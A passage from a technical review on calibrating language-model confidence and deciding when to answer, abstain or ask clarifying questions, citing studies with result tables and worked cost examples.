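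They gave correctness a weight of 2 and trained on the mix of hard and easy questions that had caused the collapse. A program then showed an answer only if the confidence exceeded 0.82, the threshold for L = 4.5. In three runs of the 1.5B model, the share of answers shown rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run of the 7B model ended with 98% of answers shown, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

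This contrasts clearly with the models that stopped answering, but it is weaker evidence of good calibration. If the accuracy and Brier figures cover the same questions, a model that was right 69% of the time and always claimed 69% confidence would score about 0.21, and one that did the same at 94% would score about 0.06. The training may therefore have improved the answers more than the model's ability to pick out its mistakes. Che and colleagues also read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small trained component and didn't test confidence stated in words.

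### Filtering answers or training the model to abstain

A filter can also use confidence without changing the model that writes the answers. Terven and colleagues compared such filters with their reinforcement-learning runs, in which Qwen3-14B learned to choose between answering and abstaining.

Their simplest filter asks the original model whether its own answer is true and measures how strongly it favours "True" over "False". A formula fitted on 500 other questions turns this into a probability. For a stronger filter, the selector, they trained a copy of the model on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. Both filters show an answer only if its estimated probability exceeds the user's threshold. The scoring rule is the one from their reinforcement learning, with 0 for an abstention. The results average thresholds of 65% and 85%:

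| Method | Answered on TriviaQA | Wrong among those | Score on TriviaQA | Score on NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Trained to abstain, best of four versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |

The selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the simple filter, made fewer errors, and scored higher in all three training runs. Those three runs took 1.9 hours of computing time, compared with 23.7 hours for twelve reinforcement-learning runs. The two kinds of training used different amounts of data, so the table compares practical results and doesn't show that reinforcement learning is inherently worse at this task.

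Changing the threshold also had a clear effect under the outside rule, whereas the model trained to abstain had hardly responded to it. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions the selector answered from about 41% to 21%, because a program compared confidence with the threshold and the model didn't have to understand the number.

### Decisions that contradict the model's own beliefs

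Models are unreliable at making this comparison themselves. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models case descriptions from 20 datasets. In one case, a student has passed none of nine courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so support is worthwhile if the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

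When prompted for a short answer, the models made decisions that contradicted their own stated probabilities between a quarter and half of the time. Those probabilities also shifted by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond random variation when the prompt included the penalties, even though the evidence about the student was the same. A system that separates confidence from decisions should therefore ask the model for its probability before mentioning any penalties.

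Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to keep their original probability and choose the action it implies. When trained to write out the calculation, three of the models made the wrong choice in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wording. Unfamiliar ways of presenting the costs caused more errors.

In another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details, such as how long the support takes to arrange. Before fine-tuning, the models given the short prompt correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11–43% of cases. After fine-tuning, five of the six did so in at least 93%. When a single model had to both check for missing costs and decide, it misapplied the costs in 12–27% of the cases that included both. Passing those cases to a model trained only to decide reduced the errors to 2–18%. This supports using separate models for the two tasks,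 though the models only flagged a missing cost and never asked anyone for it.

### Why asking needs two estimates

Confidence in the current answer is enough to choose between answering and abstaining. To decide whether to ask, the program also needs q, the chance of being right after a reply. As before, let r be the chance of having picked the intended reading and k the chance of answering correctly once the reading is settled, so that p = rk and q = k. Suppose an error costs the user 1 point and a question costs 0.3:

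| Request | r | k | p | Answer now | Ask, then answer | Abstain | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-paid football player, sport unclear | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | Ask |
| Obscure fact, clearly requested | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | Abstain |
| Familiar fact, clearly requested | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | Answer |

A perfectly calibrated model would state a confidence of 0.45 for both the football question and the obscure fact, but a clarifying question would help with only one of them. A program couldn't distinguish the two cases from this number alone. If it asked whenever confidence was low, it would ask about requests that were clear but difficult, much as a hedging model would. The same problem affects the training by Damani and colleagues. A missing paragraph and a difficult deduction both lower confidence, but a user could supply only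 the paragraph.

A trainer could teach a model to estimate q in the same way as p. The model would answer, state its confidence, and forecast its chance of being right after a reply to a clarifying question. The conversation would always continue with that question, a reply and another answer, so the trainer could use a Brier score to check both numbers. Since every conversation would include a question, the training couldn't reinforce a preference for asking.

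Hints from the simulated user would still be a problem, because they would raise even an honest forecast of q above what real users' replies can achieve. The model would also have to learn what to ask, which it can't learn from a confidence score. In the shopping game, BACE already separated the choice from the writing, but its chooser estimated rewards that had L and c built in, so new penalties would require retraining.

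*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents REVOIR, a program that makes the comparison directly. A language model proposes five things the user might want and five questions, and predicts the user's responses. REVOIR asks only if the value of asking, after penalties, is higher than the value of answering now. Messages within a word limit carry no penalty, and the penalty then rises to 1 at twice the limit. The limit applies to the user's messages too, so a short question that needs a long reply is also penalized.

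Some useful questions don't change p. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a reply may give an agent permission to act. An agent can be certain which flight the user wants and still need to ask before paying for it. A complete rule would have to handle permission separately from uncertainty.

### Telling ambiguity from missing knowledge

Estimating r and k separately would avoid relying on a simulated user for q. Researchers often call missing knowledge "epistemic" uncertainty and ambiguity "aleatoric" uncertainty, which is irreducible by definition. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that these labels fit clarification badly, since a user's reply can remove the ambiguity.

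*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) estimates ambiguity from the possible meanings of a request instead of from answers to it. A model lists ways to clarify the request, such as whether "The Office" means the American or the British series. The method groups clarifications that mean the same thing and, in one version, estimates how likely each group is. The probability of the most likely reading is then an estimate of r. Using answers would confuse ambiguity with gaps in the model's knowledge. A model that knows only one of the series may give the same date for both, which hides the ambiguity. A model that is unsure of a date may answer differently each time a clear question is reworded, which makes the question look ambiguous.

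On three benchmarks, the method scored 63.3 at detecting ambiguous requests, compared with 60.9 for methods that use answers, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The improvement is small and the result is still weak, but the method also needs far less text. Its estimates were less closely tied to the model's lack of knowledge, as a rule for deciding when to ask requires. But the possible readings of a request aren't enough to show whether a question is worthwhile. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could refer to height measured to the highest occupied floor or to the tip. If both give the same building, a user who only wants the name gains nothing from being asked. Nahum and colleagues reply that the difference may matter later in the conversation.

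CircleClar, a method by Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, keeps the answers and checks which readings the model can deal with. Take the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which is Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one:

1. The model lists all the answers it considers plausible, several times over.
2. For each answer, it writes a clearer question that should lead to that answer, for example by naming the 1967 film.
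3. It answers each clearer question several times, and the method keeps the answers that reliably return.
4. If no answer survives, the model should abstain. If one survives, it should give that answer, and if several do, it should ask.

This rule chose among the three actions better overall than prompting the model to choose directly. But the test defined the "correct" action by applying the same rule to the answers the model could actually give, and a user might disagree with that choice. Suppose a model knows only the 2016 film, with 95% confidence, and the user is equally likely to mean either film. Only one answer remains, so under the rule the model should give it, but it will be right only 47.5% of the time. With the values used above, answering scores −0.05 on average. Asking first, then answering if the user means the 2016 film and abstaining otherwise, scores 0.15. Tang and colleagues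 acknowledge that their method leaves out readings the model recognises but can't answer. It can also keep a false answer if the model consistently makes the same mistake.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes an earlier method that labels uncertainty as coming from ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. Clarifying the question reduced uncertainty most where the label was ambiguity and least where it was missing knowledge, which is some evidence that the distinction predicts when a user's reply will help.

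A separate rule could use such estimates even when the model doesn't. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when told to answer it.

None of these studies tests the full approach. Damani and colleagues and Che and colleagues trained models to estimate their chance of being right, but gave them no user to question. CircleClar and Nahum and colleagues' method estimate ambiguity by prompting existing models, without training them to do it better.

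### Unreliable confidence and unknown costs

Calibration learned on one kind of request may not carry over to another. Damani and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.03 on the training task but 0.21 elsewhere. An error that large can reverse the decision to ask. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time but reports 91% confidence, and the user's reply would always lead it to the correct answer. Asking then seems to raise the chance of a correct answer by 0.09, when it really raises it by 0.30. If the user wants questions only when they add at least 0.15, the model answers when it should ask. An underconfident model would make the opposite mistake.

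The selector trained by Terven and colleagues had this problem on NQ Open. They calibrated it on TriviaQA and didn't adjust it for the new questions. At a threshold of 65%, at most 35% of the answers it showed should have been wrong, but 46% were. At 85%, at most 15% should have been wrong, but 34% were. It would have scored higher by abstaining every time. Recalibrating on a sample of real user requests might help, but somebody would have to mark the answers to those requests as right or wrong.

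The outside rule also has to account for the burden of a question and the harm of a wrong answer to the user. A designer who sets too low a penalty on questions will get needless ones even from an honest model, just as a low c produces them in training. This mistake is easier to correct, because the designer can change the penalty without retraining the model and can set it differently for busy and patient users. But someone still has to find the right value, and asking each user about the stakes adds another question.

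Open-ended tasks are harder because an answer, such as a wedding speech, isn't simply right or wrong. Squared error can still reward honest forecasts of a rating between 0 and 1, because the forecast with the lowest expected error is the average rating, but the forecast is only as good as the ratings. Che and colleagues warn that their guarantees weaken if a judge gives credit for vague, noncommittal answers, and they limit their claims to answers that a program can check.

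For some tasks without a single right answer, the value of a decision can replace correctness, as in Dong and colleagues' method. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures this value in planning tasks where only certain people know some of the facts. A solver calculates how much worse the plan could be if a fact stays unknown. The tests include facts that leave the plan unchanged, so an evaluator can identify needless questions without annotators. This requires a task that designers can write as an optimisation problem, which is possible for a delivery schedule but hardly for a speech.
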